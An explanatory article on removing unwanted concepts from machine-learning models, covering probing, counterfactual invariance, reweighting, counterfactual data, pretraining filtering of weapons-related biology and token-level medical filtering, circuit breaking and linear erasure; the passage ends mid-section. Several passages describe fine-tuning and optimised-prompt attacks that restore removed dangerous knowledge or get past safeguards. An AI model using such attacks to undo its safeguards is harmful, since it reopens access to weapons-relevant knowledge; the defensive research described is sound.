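# Removing a model's reliance on an unwanted concept: changing the training data or erasing the concept from its representations

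## What it means for a model to rely on a concept

Machine-learning models usually learn more from their training examples than their makers wanted. A program trained on old hiring records to sort job applications can learn to favour men. A language model trained on a large part of the public web picks up some virology that could help a person build a weapon, and it may also pick up a tendency to agree with the user. Researchers try to remove one such thing from a model while leaving the rest alone, and they call this concept removal, debiasing or machine unlearning, among other names. A concept here is a property of the input or of the model's behaviour that people can name and label, such as an applicant's gender, medical content in a document, or flattery in an answer.

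Someone who says a model "has" an unwanted concept may mean that an observer can predict the concept from the model's internal representations, that the model's output depends on the concept, or that the model would start using the concept again after a little more training, even if its output doesn't depend on it now. People often conflate these claims, which causes much of the confusion about whether removal methods work.

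### Representations, training and probes

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers (a vector) and then computes its answer from that vector. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) write this as two functions. An encoder h maps the input x to a vector h(x), called the representation, and a classifier c maps the representation to a label, so the prediction is c(h(x)). A large language model has many representations, because each of its many layers computes a new vector for every token (a word or a piece of one).

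Training sets the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of chosen material, for instance to make the model answer questions politely or, if an attacker does it, to restore something the developer removed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on 550 billion tokens and then attacked them by fine-tuning on about 300 million, less than a thousandth as many. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) argue that pretraining gives a model its capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and that later training mostly draws them out in a usable form. If that is right, a capability that fine-tuning appears to have removed may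 still be in the model.

To find out what a representation contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from the representation. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, describe a typical case. Researchers freeze the weights of a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, feed it new sentences, and train a probe on the resulting vectors to predict whether the main verb is in the past or the present tense. If the probe does well, the representation encodes tense, but this doesn't show that the network uses tense for its task.

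### Encoded versus used

Ravichander and colleagues checked that last step by retraining their networks on sentence pairs that were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They compared these networks with ones trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. The probe's accuracy barely changed. On the simplest network, it recovered tense 82.2% of the time after past-tense training and 82.4% after ordinary training, where guessing gives 50%. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started from. When the networks started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 60%.

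Another way to test whether a model relies on a concept is to delete the concept from its representations and measure how its performance changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. A probe could tell from BERT's final representation whether a word begins a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Removing that information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by only about four points. BERT therefore relied much more on parts of speech than on where phrases begin, although the probe's accuracy for parts of speech was only slightly higher, at 92%.

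That study used a crude deletion method, which trains a linear probe, removes the direction the probe found, and repeats, sometimes for hundreds of directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with more precise methods and found that in two cases out of three it damaged the main task less than random deletion did, which makes its results hard to interpret. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced one of the more precise methods, repeated the part-of-speech experiment and removed only 17 dimensions where the older method removed 360. The largest effect moved from layer 6 of BERT to layer 11, which changed the conclusion about where BERT uses part of speech. That conclusion still differed from the probing results, since probes detect parts of speech best in earlier layers.

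Newer models also show a gap between what can be read from their representations and what they use. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 14B a linear readout can often identify a word's broader category, but the directions it finds only weakly control the model's word predictions. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that deleting readable task variables from a puzzle-solving network did about as much harm as deleting random ones.

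Under the cleanest definition, which is causal, a model relies on a concept if its output changes when the concept changes and all else stays fixed. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines the absence of reliance. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been had the concept taken the value z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to the concept if, for all values z and z′, f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) with probability one. For example, a program that scores a restaurant reviewer's mood should return the same score if "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food" in the review.

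Kumar and colleagues apply the same idea inside the model. A coordinate of the representation is a concept-causal feature if changing the concept, and with it the input, changes its value. If a representation contains such features but the classifier on top does not use them, the model encodes the concept without relying on it.

*LEACE* connects the two ideas through information. It acknowledges that "using" a concept is often vaguely defined, but says a model can use a concept only if its output, and hence its representations, carry information about that concept. Erasure is therefore meant to stop the rest of the model from using a concept by making it unrecoverable from the representations. This works at least when the predictors that erasure blocks are as powerful as the rest of the model. But carrying information about a concept isn't sufficient for using it, as a small example shows.

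### A toy dataset

Suppose 100 people each have a task label W that a model should predict and a concept Z that it should ignore. W is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, and Z is 1 for women and 0 for men.

| | Z = 1 | Z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1 | 40 | 10 |
| W = 0 | 10 | 40 |

The representation of each person is x = (x1, x2). The first coordinate is +1 if W = 1 and −1 if W = 0. The second is +1 if Z = 1 and −1 if Z = 0. Changing a person's Z while holding everything else fixed flips only x2, so only x2 is a concept-causal feature.

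A classifier that reads only x1 gets every profession right. Changing a person's gender doesn't change its answer, so it doesn't rely on Z at all. Yet an observer who sees only the output, and guesses "woman" whenever it is "nurse", is right for 40 + 40 people out of 100, because profession and gender are correlated in the data. Kumar and colleagues call this 80% rate of agreement the predictive correlation. They point out that a probe would still have about that accuracy even if the concept's own features were perfectly removed, but that a probe accuracy of 80% does not show that those features are gone.

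Two other classifiers make useful comparisons.

| Classifier's output | Correct about W | Z guessed correctly from the output | Outputs that change when Z flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign of x1 | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| sign of x2 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| sign of x1 · x2 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

People worry about the classifier that reads x2 because it judges profession by gender and still gets 80% right, so its overall accuracy can make it look acceptable. The product x1 · x2 is contrived and useless for the task, but it matters for the theory. Its output is +1 for 80% of the women and 80% of the men, so on its own the output carries no information about gender, yet flipping gender flips the answer for every person. (Combined with the person's profession, the output reveals their gender.) Reliance on a concept therefore usually requires the output to carry information about it, with exceptions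 where effects cancel. More generally, according to Veitch and colleagues, statistical independence between output and concept is necessary for invariance under suitable causal assumptions, but never sufficient. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) also proves that no set of independence conditions bounds how often the output would change if the concept did.

In the toy data, x1 is also a proxy for Z, meaning a feature correlated with the concept from which one can infer it. Dropping a sensitive attribute from the inputs does little when proxies for it remain. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of names in a résumé, which reveal gender even after the gender field is removed. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes a feature's capacity to stand in for an attribute from its actual use in a decision. For example, a zip code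 may predict race well whether or not a lender's model uses it. Even when a model does use a proxy, there may be a good reason for it. The x1 classifier uses x1 because x1 is the profession, although x1 also predicts gender. Whether a model should be free to use such a feature depends on the application and can't be determined with a probe.

### What a little more training brings back

The x1 classifier gives x2 no weight, but x2 is still available to it. If the classifier is trained further on a few cases in which gender decides the answer, it will start using x2 almost at once. A model can therefore pass a test of reliance even though a little more training would make it fail.

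This happens in experiments with removal methods. *UnAct* (2026) edits an image classifier so that it no longer recognises one class of pictures, then fine-tunes it on a handful of pictures from that class mixed with others. After five steps, the edited model was back to 87.3% accuracy on the removed class, while a model retrained from scratch without that class was still at 0.0%. Before the fine-tuning, the two models would have been hard to tell apart by their answers, although only the retrained one lacked the knowledge. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied small networks whose encoding researchers can read directly, and found that erased knowledge could return even during training on unrelated examples.

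### Three tests of success

Each of the three claims has its own test. Predictability is the accuracy of the best probe compared with a constant guess, and it means little unless the allowed probes are specified. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) call a representation guarded when no predictor from a specified family can recover the concept from it. They show that a later classifier with more than two output classes can sometimes still recover the concept. In the toy data, predictability can't fall below 80% as long as x1 stays intact.

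A model relies on a concept if its output changes under a counterfactual input, in which the concept is altered and the rest is held fixed. This test is easy to run when the concept is the length of a sentence, but very hard when it is the gender of a tweet's author, because nobody knows exactly which words a different author would have chosen. For such cases, Kumar and colleagues compare the model's accuracy with that of a classifier known not to use the concept, looking only at people who break the correlation. In the toy data, these are the 20 people whose W and Z differ, and the x2 classifier gets all of them wrong. On synthetic text, where the researchers could also run the counterfactual test, the two measures agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83.

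Relearning cost is the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore what was removed. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measures it by counting the tokens of medical text a model must train on before it predicts unseen medical articles as well as a model that never had medicine removed. O'Brien and colleagues instead fix the amount of fine-tuning an attacker can do and report how much of the removed knowledge returns. The same method can look resistant by one measure and fragile by the other, so a claim of resistance needs to state which measure it uses.

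### Two routes and three targets

One way to remove a model's reliance on a concept is to change its training data. In the toy data, a developer could add 30 male nurses and 30 female surgeons, so that each combination of gender and profession has 40 people. Gender would then no longer be correlated with profession, and putting weight on x2 would not help the model predict profession. For language models, developers usually filter the data by removing documents or tokens about a topic from the corpus before pretraining.

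The other approach edits the representations instead of the training data. In the toy data, that means setting x2 to zero for everyone. Real networks don't have a separate coordinate for each concept, so LEACE calculates a transformation that removes all the information about the concept that a linear predictor could use, while changing the vectors as little as possible. To remove a whole field of knowledge, researchers more often retrain the weights so that the model's vectors for that topic become noise.

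How well either route works, and how much each test matters, seems to depend on the concept being removed. With a spurious or sensitive attribute, such as gender in a hiring tool, the harm comes from the model relying on it. If the model's decisions stay the same when gender changes, it may not matter that the model could tell men from women, so the counterfactual test comes closest to measuring that harm.

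For dangerous knowledge, developers distinguish a forget domain, the material the model should not know, from a retain domain, the material it should keep. Rathi and Radford use medicine as the forget domain and the related field of biology as the retain domain, because the models they could train were too small to show truly dangerous abilities. Removing predictability is a poor goal here, because a model that can tell a question is about medicine is better placed to decline it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. How much training a model needs to relearn the material matters far more, particularly when anyone can download and fine-tune its weights.

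The last target is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as producing toxic text or telling users what they want to hear. The counterfactual test suits some dispositions well. For example, a tester can ask the same factual question twice, with the user leaning towards opposite answers, and see whether the model's answer follows. It is much less clear whether filtering can remove a disposition. Filtering biology text worked for O'Brien and colleagues, but other groups had found that filtering toxic text sometimes left models easier to attack. To explain the difference, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, while a disposition needs no precise knowledge. This is a hypothesis that their experiments on removing knowledge did not directly test.

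## Changing the training data: counterfactual examples, reweighting and filtering

Kumar and colleagues prove that training often produces a classifier that uses the unwanted concept, even when the task features give perfect accuracy on their own. For example, a classifier trained on the toy data may use gender even though x1 alone is enough to get every profession right. Developers change the training data to remove whatever made the concept useful during training, so it helps to know what that was.

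### Why training picks up a concept it doesn't need

A linear classifier for the toy data computes a score, w1·x1 + w2·x2, and answers "nurse" when the score is positive. The points with a score of zero form its decision boundary, and the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example is the margin. Usually many classifiers separate the examples perfectly. Max-margin training picks the one with the largest margin, and logistic regression, a common way to fit a linear classifier, approaches the same solution if trained long enough on separable data.

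Suppose the evidence of a person's profession varies in strength. The 80 people who fit the stereotype (female nurses and male surgeons) have x1 = ±1, and the 20 exceptions have x1 = ±2. A classifier that reads only x1 has a margin of 1. A second classifier computes 2·x1 + x2, which gives a female nurse 2 + 1 = 3 and a male nurse 4 − 1 = 3. Dividing by the length of the weight vector, √5, turns these scores into distances, so the margin is 3/√5, or about 1.34. Both classifiers get all 100 people right, but max-margin training produces the second, which uses gender. For a new applicant whose x1 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, gender alone decides the answer. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible, because a group of 40 is more likely than a group of 10 to include someone whose record is hard to read.

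The general result concerns the clean classifier, meaning the best one that uses only task features, and its margin points, the training examples nearest its boundary. If the concept's features would classify those few points correctly, max-margin training gives the concept some weight. The proof mixes a little of the concept into the clean classifier while keeping the overall size of the weights fixed:

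c(z) = α (w·z_m) + ‖w‖ √(1 − α²) (ε·z_p)

Here z_m holds the task features, z_p holds the concept's features, w is the clean classifier's weight vector, scaled so that the margin points score 1, and ε is a unit vector that classifies the margin points correctly. For those points, reducing α from 1 to 1 − δ lowers the first term by δ and raises the second by an amount proportional to about √(2δ), which is larger than δ when δ is small. Examples further from the boundary already score above 1 and stay above it when δ is small. Every example therefore scores above 1, so the margin has grown.

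When the task feature is a single number, the condition is also necessary. In the original toy data everyone has x1 = ±1, so all 100 people are margin points. Gender misclassifies 20 of them, so the max-margin classifier doesn't use gender. Whether it relies on a correlated concept therefore also depends on whether the people who break the correlation are among the margin points. The proof assumes a frozen representation with task and concept in separate coordinates. Kumar and colleagues chose this setup to make a clean classifier as easy to learn as possible.

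### Reweighting

One remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that go against the correlation. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formula, in which an example with label y and attribute c gets the weight P(y)·P(c) / P(y, c). This is how common the combination would be if label and attribute were independent, divided by how common it actually is. In the toy data, half the people are nurses and half are women, so each combination would make up 0.25 of the total if the two were independent.

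| Group | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 40 | 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 | 25 |
| Male nurses | 10 | 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5 | 25 |
| Female surgeons | 10 | 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5 | 25 |
| Male surgeons | 40 | 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 | 25 |

The correlation between gender and profession falls from 0.6 to zero. The accuracy of the classifier that uses only x2 falls from 80% without weighting to 50% with it, which is no better than chance.

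Reweighting gives a few people much of the total weight. A common way to measure this is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the toy data it is 64, so the 100 weighted examples are worth about as much as 64 equally weighted ones. If the groups were 48, 2, 2 and 48 instead, the weights would be 0.52 and 12.5, and the 100 examples would be worth only about 15. Reweighting couldn't help if there were no male nurses at all. It also amplifies chance patterns in the small groups. *CoBA* (2025), which proposes a different remedy, warns that reweighting can add new biases by overemphasising irrelevant features. In the toy data, a quirk that a few of the ten male nurses happen to share would count two and a half times as much as it did before reweighting.

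The max-margin argument still holds after reweighting, because reweighting doesn't move any example and so leaves the margin unchanged. In the version of the toy data with x1 = ±2 for the exceptions, logistic regression that runs long enough arrives at 2·x1 + x2 with or without reweighting. Large neural networks can fit almost any training set perfectly, so this concerns them too. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents a library for testing text classifiers when the sources of their data change, describes earlier work on models with more parameters than they needed to fit the data. In that work, giving the minority group more weight failed, but discarding majority examples until the groups were equal in size could achieve low error on the minority.

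Discarding examples changes which points lie near the decision boundary. For example, cutting the female nurses from 40 to 10 also removes most of the borderline ones. The evidence is mixed, since a later comparison found the two approaches competitive on common benchmarks. For pretrained models, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* cites a result that fine-tuning on a small balanced dataset can produce a much more robust model than fine-tuning on a large imbalanced one.

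### Counterfactual examples

Developers can also create the missing examples. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to edit film reviews. Workers saw each review's sentiment label and had to revise the text so that the opposite label applied, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed a "highly fascinating" film to a "highly expected" one. Others changed the star rating, or put quotation marks around praise to make it sarcastic. Workers earned 65 cents per revision, which took about five minutes, and the whole project, including a second task, cost $10,778.

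These edits change the label and leave the concept unchanged. In the toy data, this would mean rewriting a female nurse's record just enough to make her a surgeon, so that women appear equally often in both professions. Nobody has to know in advance which concepts are spurious. A linear classifier trained only on the original reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. Editors had no reason to change those words when reversing a review's sentiment, so each word appeared about equally often with both labels in the combined original and edited reviews, and stopped predicting sentiment.

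The table gives accuracy for two models, a support vector machine (a max-margin classifier, here working from word counts) and BERT.

| Training reviews | SVM, original test | SVM, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
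| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

After training on original reviews, the SVM did no better than guessing on revised ones, and doubling the amount of original data barely helped. Training on both kinds fixed this but lowered the SVM's score on the original test by one or two points. BERT did much better on revised reviews even when trained only on originals, perhaps because its pretraining had covered far more varied text.

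The gains on revised reviews somewhat overstate the benefit, since the training data included the same kind of edits. Text from other sources is a fairer test. With equal amounts of training data, BERT trained on the mixed set scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, compared with 80.0% for BERT trained only on originals. On Twitter posts, the scores were 82.9% and 79.3%. Nearly every other model Kaushik and colleagues tried also improved.

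Their other task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. A network given only the hypotheses still classified 69% of pairs correctly, because the people who wrote them had left clues to the label in their wording. The edited data pairs the same hypothesis with different premises and therefore different labels, which makes those clues unreliable. A network trained only on hypotheses from the mixed data scored 44% on the original test, compared with 35% for always giving the most common answer.

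*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) later studied the same task, comparing edited sentence pairs with the same number of newly written ordinary ones. Adding edited pairs improved performance on data from other sources, but ordinary pairs helped just as much, and the improvement correlated with the variety of phrases in the data. The edited data also made models less robust on some challenge examples. If an edit takes a worker as long as a new example, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

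Joshi and He's explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) is that any one edit changes only some of the features that legitimately determine a label. The unchanged features then appear with both labels, just as "horror" does, and the model learns to ignore them even though they are good evidence. For instance, if most editors flip a review by swapping adjectives, a model may learn to ignore a statement that the viewer walked out halfway through. Editors' habits can also strengthen a spurious correlation. In inference data, negation is known to be correlated with contradiction, and "no" was among the ten words that Kaushik and colleagues' workers inserted most often when they turned a hypothesis that followed from the premise into one that contradicted it. Joshi and He conclude that counterfactual data needs more diverse edits than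 workers had been supplying.

### When counterfactuals beat reweighting

Feder and colleagues change the unwanted concept in training examples and keep the label, which requires knowing what the concept is. Their main example is a model that predicts a patient's condition from hospital notes. Patients with certain conditions tend to see certain caregivers, so the model can learn to rely on a caregiver's writing style instead of the medical content, and then fail at another hospital. The ideal training set would contain every patient's note as each caregiver would have written it.

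Their theory explains when generating counterfactuals is worth the effort. For reweighting, the main term in the bound on a classifier's error is √(2d·log(1/δ)/N), where N is the number of examples, δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails, and d grows as the label and the attribute become more dependent. For exact counterfactuals, the corresponding term is √(log(1/δ)/N), without d. Training on exact counterfactuals therefore takes fewer examples, and the advantage is largest when the correlation is strong, which is also when the effective sample size in the toy data falls from 64 to 15. But generated notes are never exact, so the bound adds a penalty for the distance between their distribution and that of the real counterfactuals.

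A model that only imitates a caregiver's notes can mistake the patients' illness for the caregiver's style. If one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always writes the reading down, an imitation might invent high readings for everyone. To avoid this, Feder and colleagues match each patient with another who has similar medications and laboratory results. They represent the notes as vectors, take the difference between the matched patient's earlier and later notes, and add it to the first patient's earlier note. In another version, they ask a language model to rewrite a text in the style of matched examples.

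Their models were trained on one hospital system's records and tested on records from elsewhere. In identifying clinical conditions, the generated notes raised precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) by more than seven points and recall (the share of correct items that the model flags) by more than eight. Reweighting also helped, but less. In a smaller experiment, they sampled restaurant reviews so that mentions of food correlated with the rating at 0.72. On data without that correlation, a plain classifier reached 64% accuracy, compared with 68% with reweighting and 75% with matched rewriting. Asking a language model for more reviews, with no matching, lowered accuracy to 62%. On synthetic data, reweighting did better than counterfactuals only when the counterfactuals were badly damaged.

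Language models have since done much of the editing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) first finds the two-word phrases that most strongly predict a label in inference data. A language model then rewrites the premise of examples that contain such a phrase so that the label flips while the hypothesis stays the same. Because the phrase now appears with conflicting labels, its predictive value drops to around 50%. Unlike the film-review approach, this method requires naming the spurious feature, but the search for suspicious phrases is automatic. *CoBA* breaks a text into short subject–relation–object statements before changing it, so that one procedure can address several biases together.

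A similar problem arises when developers train chat models. They often use a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, which can learn to reward length if the better answers in its training data also tend to be longer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes two kinds of added data to address this. In one, a language model changes an answer in a single respect that actually affects quality, and the label marks the better version. In the other, two answers are paired with an unrelated question and labeled "tie". Since neither answers the question, the reward model learns that their other differences shouldn't affect the score. This method applies the balancing idea from classifiers to the training of language models, but changes only the reward model's data, not the pretraining corpus.

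### Filtering documents

Rebalancing is little help against dangerous knowledge, because an evenly balanced collection of virology papers still teaches virology. Developers filter the papers out instead.

O'Brien and colleagues built a filter to catch biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They started from 24,453 papers associated with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They ran a large language model on the 15,231 papers in their training split to extract technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, then used it to check each term again for relevance. They also dropped terms common in general biology papers. The final blocklist had 6,178 entries, such as "filoviruses" and "virological surveillance".

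A text search, which takes little compute, checks every document in the corpus against this list. Documents with fewer than two blocked terms, almost 92% of the pretraining corpus, go straight into the training data. The rest go to a classifier that O'Brien and colleagues made by fine-tuning ModernBERT, a relatively small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier is meant to keep harmless text, such as a general biology article that happens to use two of the terms. Because the original papers were all scientific prose, the classifier's training data also included versions rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, along with ordinary web pages. The classifier processes long documents in chunks and rejects a document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, a very low threshold that favours removing too much.

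Building and running the whole pipeline took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. Without the classifier, the filter is stricter and rejects every document with two blocked terms. O'Brien and colleagues used this strict rule on the 500 billion tokens of web text that make up most of pretraining, and it removed 8.42% of documents. For the last 50 billion tokens, a mixture with much more science and instruction-following text, they tried both the strict rule (the "strong" filter), which removed 9.36% of documents, and the version with the classifier (the "weak" filter), which removed 4.96%. The models have 6.9 billion parameters, and the filtered ones were trained on a little repeated text to reach the full 550 billion tokens.

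Many WMDP-Bio questions can be answered from the options alone, which complicated measuring the result. Always picking the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that three other language models could all answer without seeing the question. They also ran a cloze version, which compares the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the options together.

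| Training data | Multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the cloze test, the filtered models score at or near chance, and their general knowledge is roughly unchanged. On multiple choice, they still score nine or ten points above chance, which could be because they retain some knowledge or because the cleaned-up test still contains clues. Unfamiliarity with the question format doesn't explain their lower scores. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra practice on multiple-choice questions, both improved by about two points, so the gap remained.

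### Where circuit breaking did better

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which modifies a trained model so that its internal activations point in unrelated directions on harmful text but stay the same on harmless text. Before any tampering with the weights, the two methods performed similarly, although circuit breaking suppressed multiple-choice answers more and filtering did slightly better on the cloze test. Circuit breaking held up better when the prompt contained 16 example questions with answers, while filtering did better on average against prompts containing a string of tokens optimised to break the safeguard.

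Filtering and circuit breaking differed most clearly when the model could look up the answer. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from abstracts of biology papers, each easy to answer with the abstract and hard without it. Filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. They lacked the facts but could still use them when supplied, so a search tool would restore much of what the filter had removed. Models with circuit breaking often failed even with the abstract in the prompt. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the broadest protection. A filtered model's ability to use supplied material can be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology and withhold it from everyone else.

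Adding false information to the training data worked less well than filtering out the sensitive papers. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite those papers with errors, subtle in one version and glaring in another, and added the results to the last phase of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and the filtered models often scored higher on the biology test after training on the fake papers. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions, and that the errors, invented separately for each paper, did not give the models a coherent false belief.

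### Costs and current use

Developers already filter training data, but they usually don't publish enough detail for outsiders to judge the result. Some makers of biological models have been more specific about what they leave out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and that the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes many viral proteins. But nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. The paper therefore compares protein models of several sizes, pretrained with different levels of filtering.

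The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering effective against some undesired capabilities but lists high cost among its difficulties. Running a filter takes little compute compared with training the model, as the 0.83% above shows, but testing whether the filter worked requires pretraining one model from scratch and another for comparison. A $476,000 computing contract covered the pretraining runs for O'Brien and colleagues' fairly modest models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes experiments with pretraining data as expensive and error-prone, with slow feedback.

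### Filtering tokens

Removing whole documents discards useful text when only a sentence or two is about the unwanted topic. For example, an article on growing vegetables indoors may mention food poisoning once. If a document filter keeps the article, the model can still learn from that mention, because models learn from short fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases in English pages. Rathi and Radford therefore filter individual tokens, using medicine as the unwanted topic.

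Their main difficulty was getting labels, since nobody has marked millions of tokens as medical or not. They took them from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable kind of text. Language models described each feature and classified 600 of them as medical. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features respond to it at least four standard deviations above their average. Neighbouring tokens are also labelled medical if at least one of the features responds to them at all, and this rule repeats until no more tokens are added. The label can therefore cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

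Running that procedure over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used it to label 8.2 million tokens and trained a small classifier on them. The classifier combines two language models, one that processes text forwards and one backwards, because whether "virus" has its medical or its computing sense may depend on the words after it. On held-out web text, its F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier based on the larger ModernBERT. Training classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents produced only slightly worse filters, which is useful for subjects where no suitable autoencoder exists.

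Once the classifier has marked the medical tokens, there are two ways to filter them. Loss masking keeps them in the text as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token removal replaces each one with a placeholder, so the model doesn't see it. Masking leaves sentences intact, but the model may still form useful representations of the medical words it reads. Removal prevents that but leaves gaps in the text.

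Rathi and Radford measure the effect by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, it would need less than a 7,000th of the computation used to train the token-filtered model, and about a 30th of that used for the document-filtered model. Both slowdowns in learning were greater for larger models. The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how little medicine the model learned, not how much training it would need to learn it later. Because this measure depends on predicting text, which token filtering interferes with, Rathi and Radford also tested the models on questions.

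On two medical exams, the filtered models scored near chance. They kept their general science and non-science knowledge, though token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology. When answering common health questions in their own words, models with token filtering were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, as graded by another language model. One wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Document filtering had a milder effect. In a separate comparison of models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied how much text the filters removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering always reduced biology knowledge less than document filtering did. Stricter filters removed more medical knowledge but also hurt performance in all areas. The missing text affected larger models less.

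Glarou and Jaggi have since built on filtering. Their method adds a training signal that works against medical knowledge during pretraining, and it achieved a better trade-off between removing that knowledge and keeping general ability when they also filtered the documents. Without the filter, ordinary training keeps teaching the model the medical knowledge that the added signal is meant to suppress.

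### Recognising and refusing the missing subject

Rathi and Radford tested whether filtered models can still recognise medicine by training linear probes to tell medical tokens from others. The probes did only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

They then fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer everything else normally. Only token removal improved the results of this training. After token removal, a model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. Loss masking led to slightly fewer refusals than no filtering. After document filtering, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

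Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't, which is easier than judging whether a familiar word appears in an objectionable context. Consistent with this, probes on filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, presumably because the vocabulary of both was unfamiliar. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would find it hard to set different rules for different branches of medicine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises a related difficulty with cybersecurity, where the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to defend it, and lists filtering for such subjects as an open question.

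## Erasing a concept with linear algebra

Concept erasure edits the vectors that a finished model computes, so it doesn't require training on new data. A function r is inserted between the encoder h and the classifier c, so the prediction becomes c(r(h(x))) instead of c(h(x)). Ideally, r deletes the concept and changes nothing else. The best-understood methods use a linear r, which multiplies the vector by a matrix and may add a constant. These methods prevent only linear predictors from recovering the concept, and nonlinear predictors can often still recover it.

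### Removing one probe after another

Early methods removed a direction that a person had picked, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learned the directions from labelled examples instead. Their method is iterative null-space projection, or INLP, which Elazar and colleagues used in their experiments on BERT. A linear probe scores a representation x by its dot product with a weight vector w, so it uses only the part of x that points along w. INLP subtracts that part:

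x′ = x − w (w·x) / (w·w)

The new vector lies in the probe's null space, the set of vectors whose dot product with w is zero, so the probe gives every example the same score. A second probe can often still predict the concept from another direction. INLP therefore trains a new probe on the edited vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats until no probe does better than always giving the most common answer.

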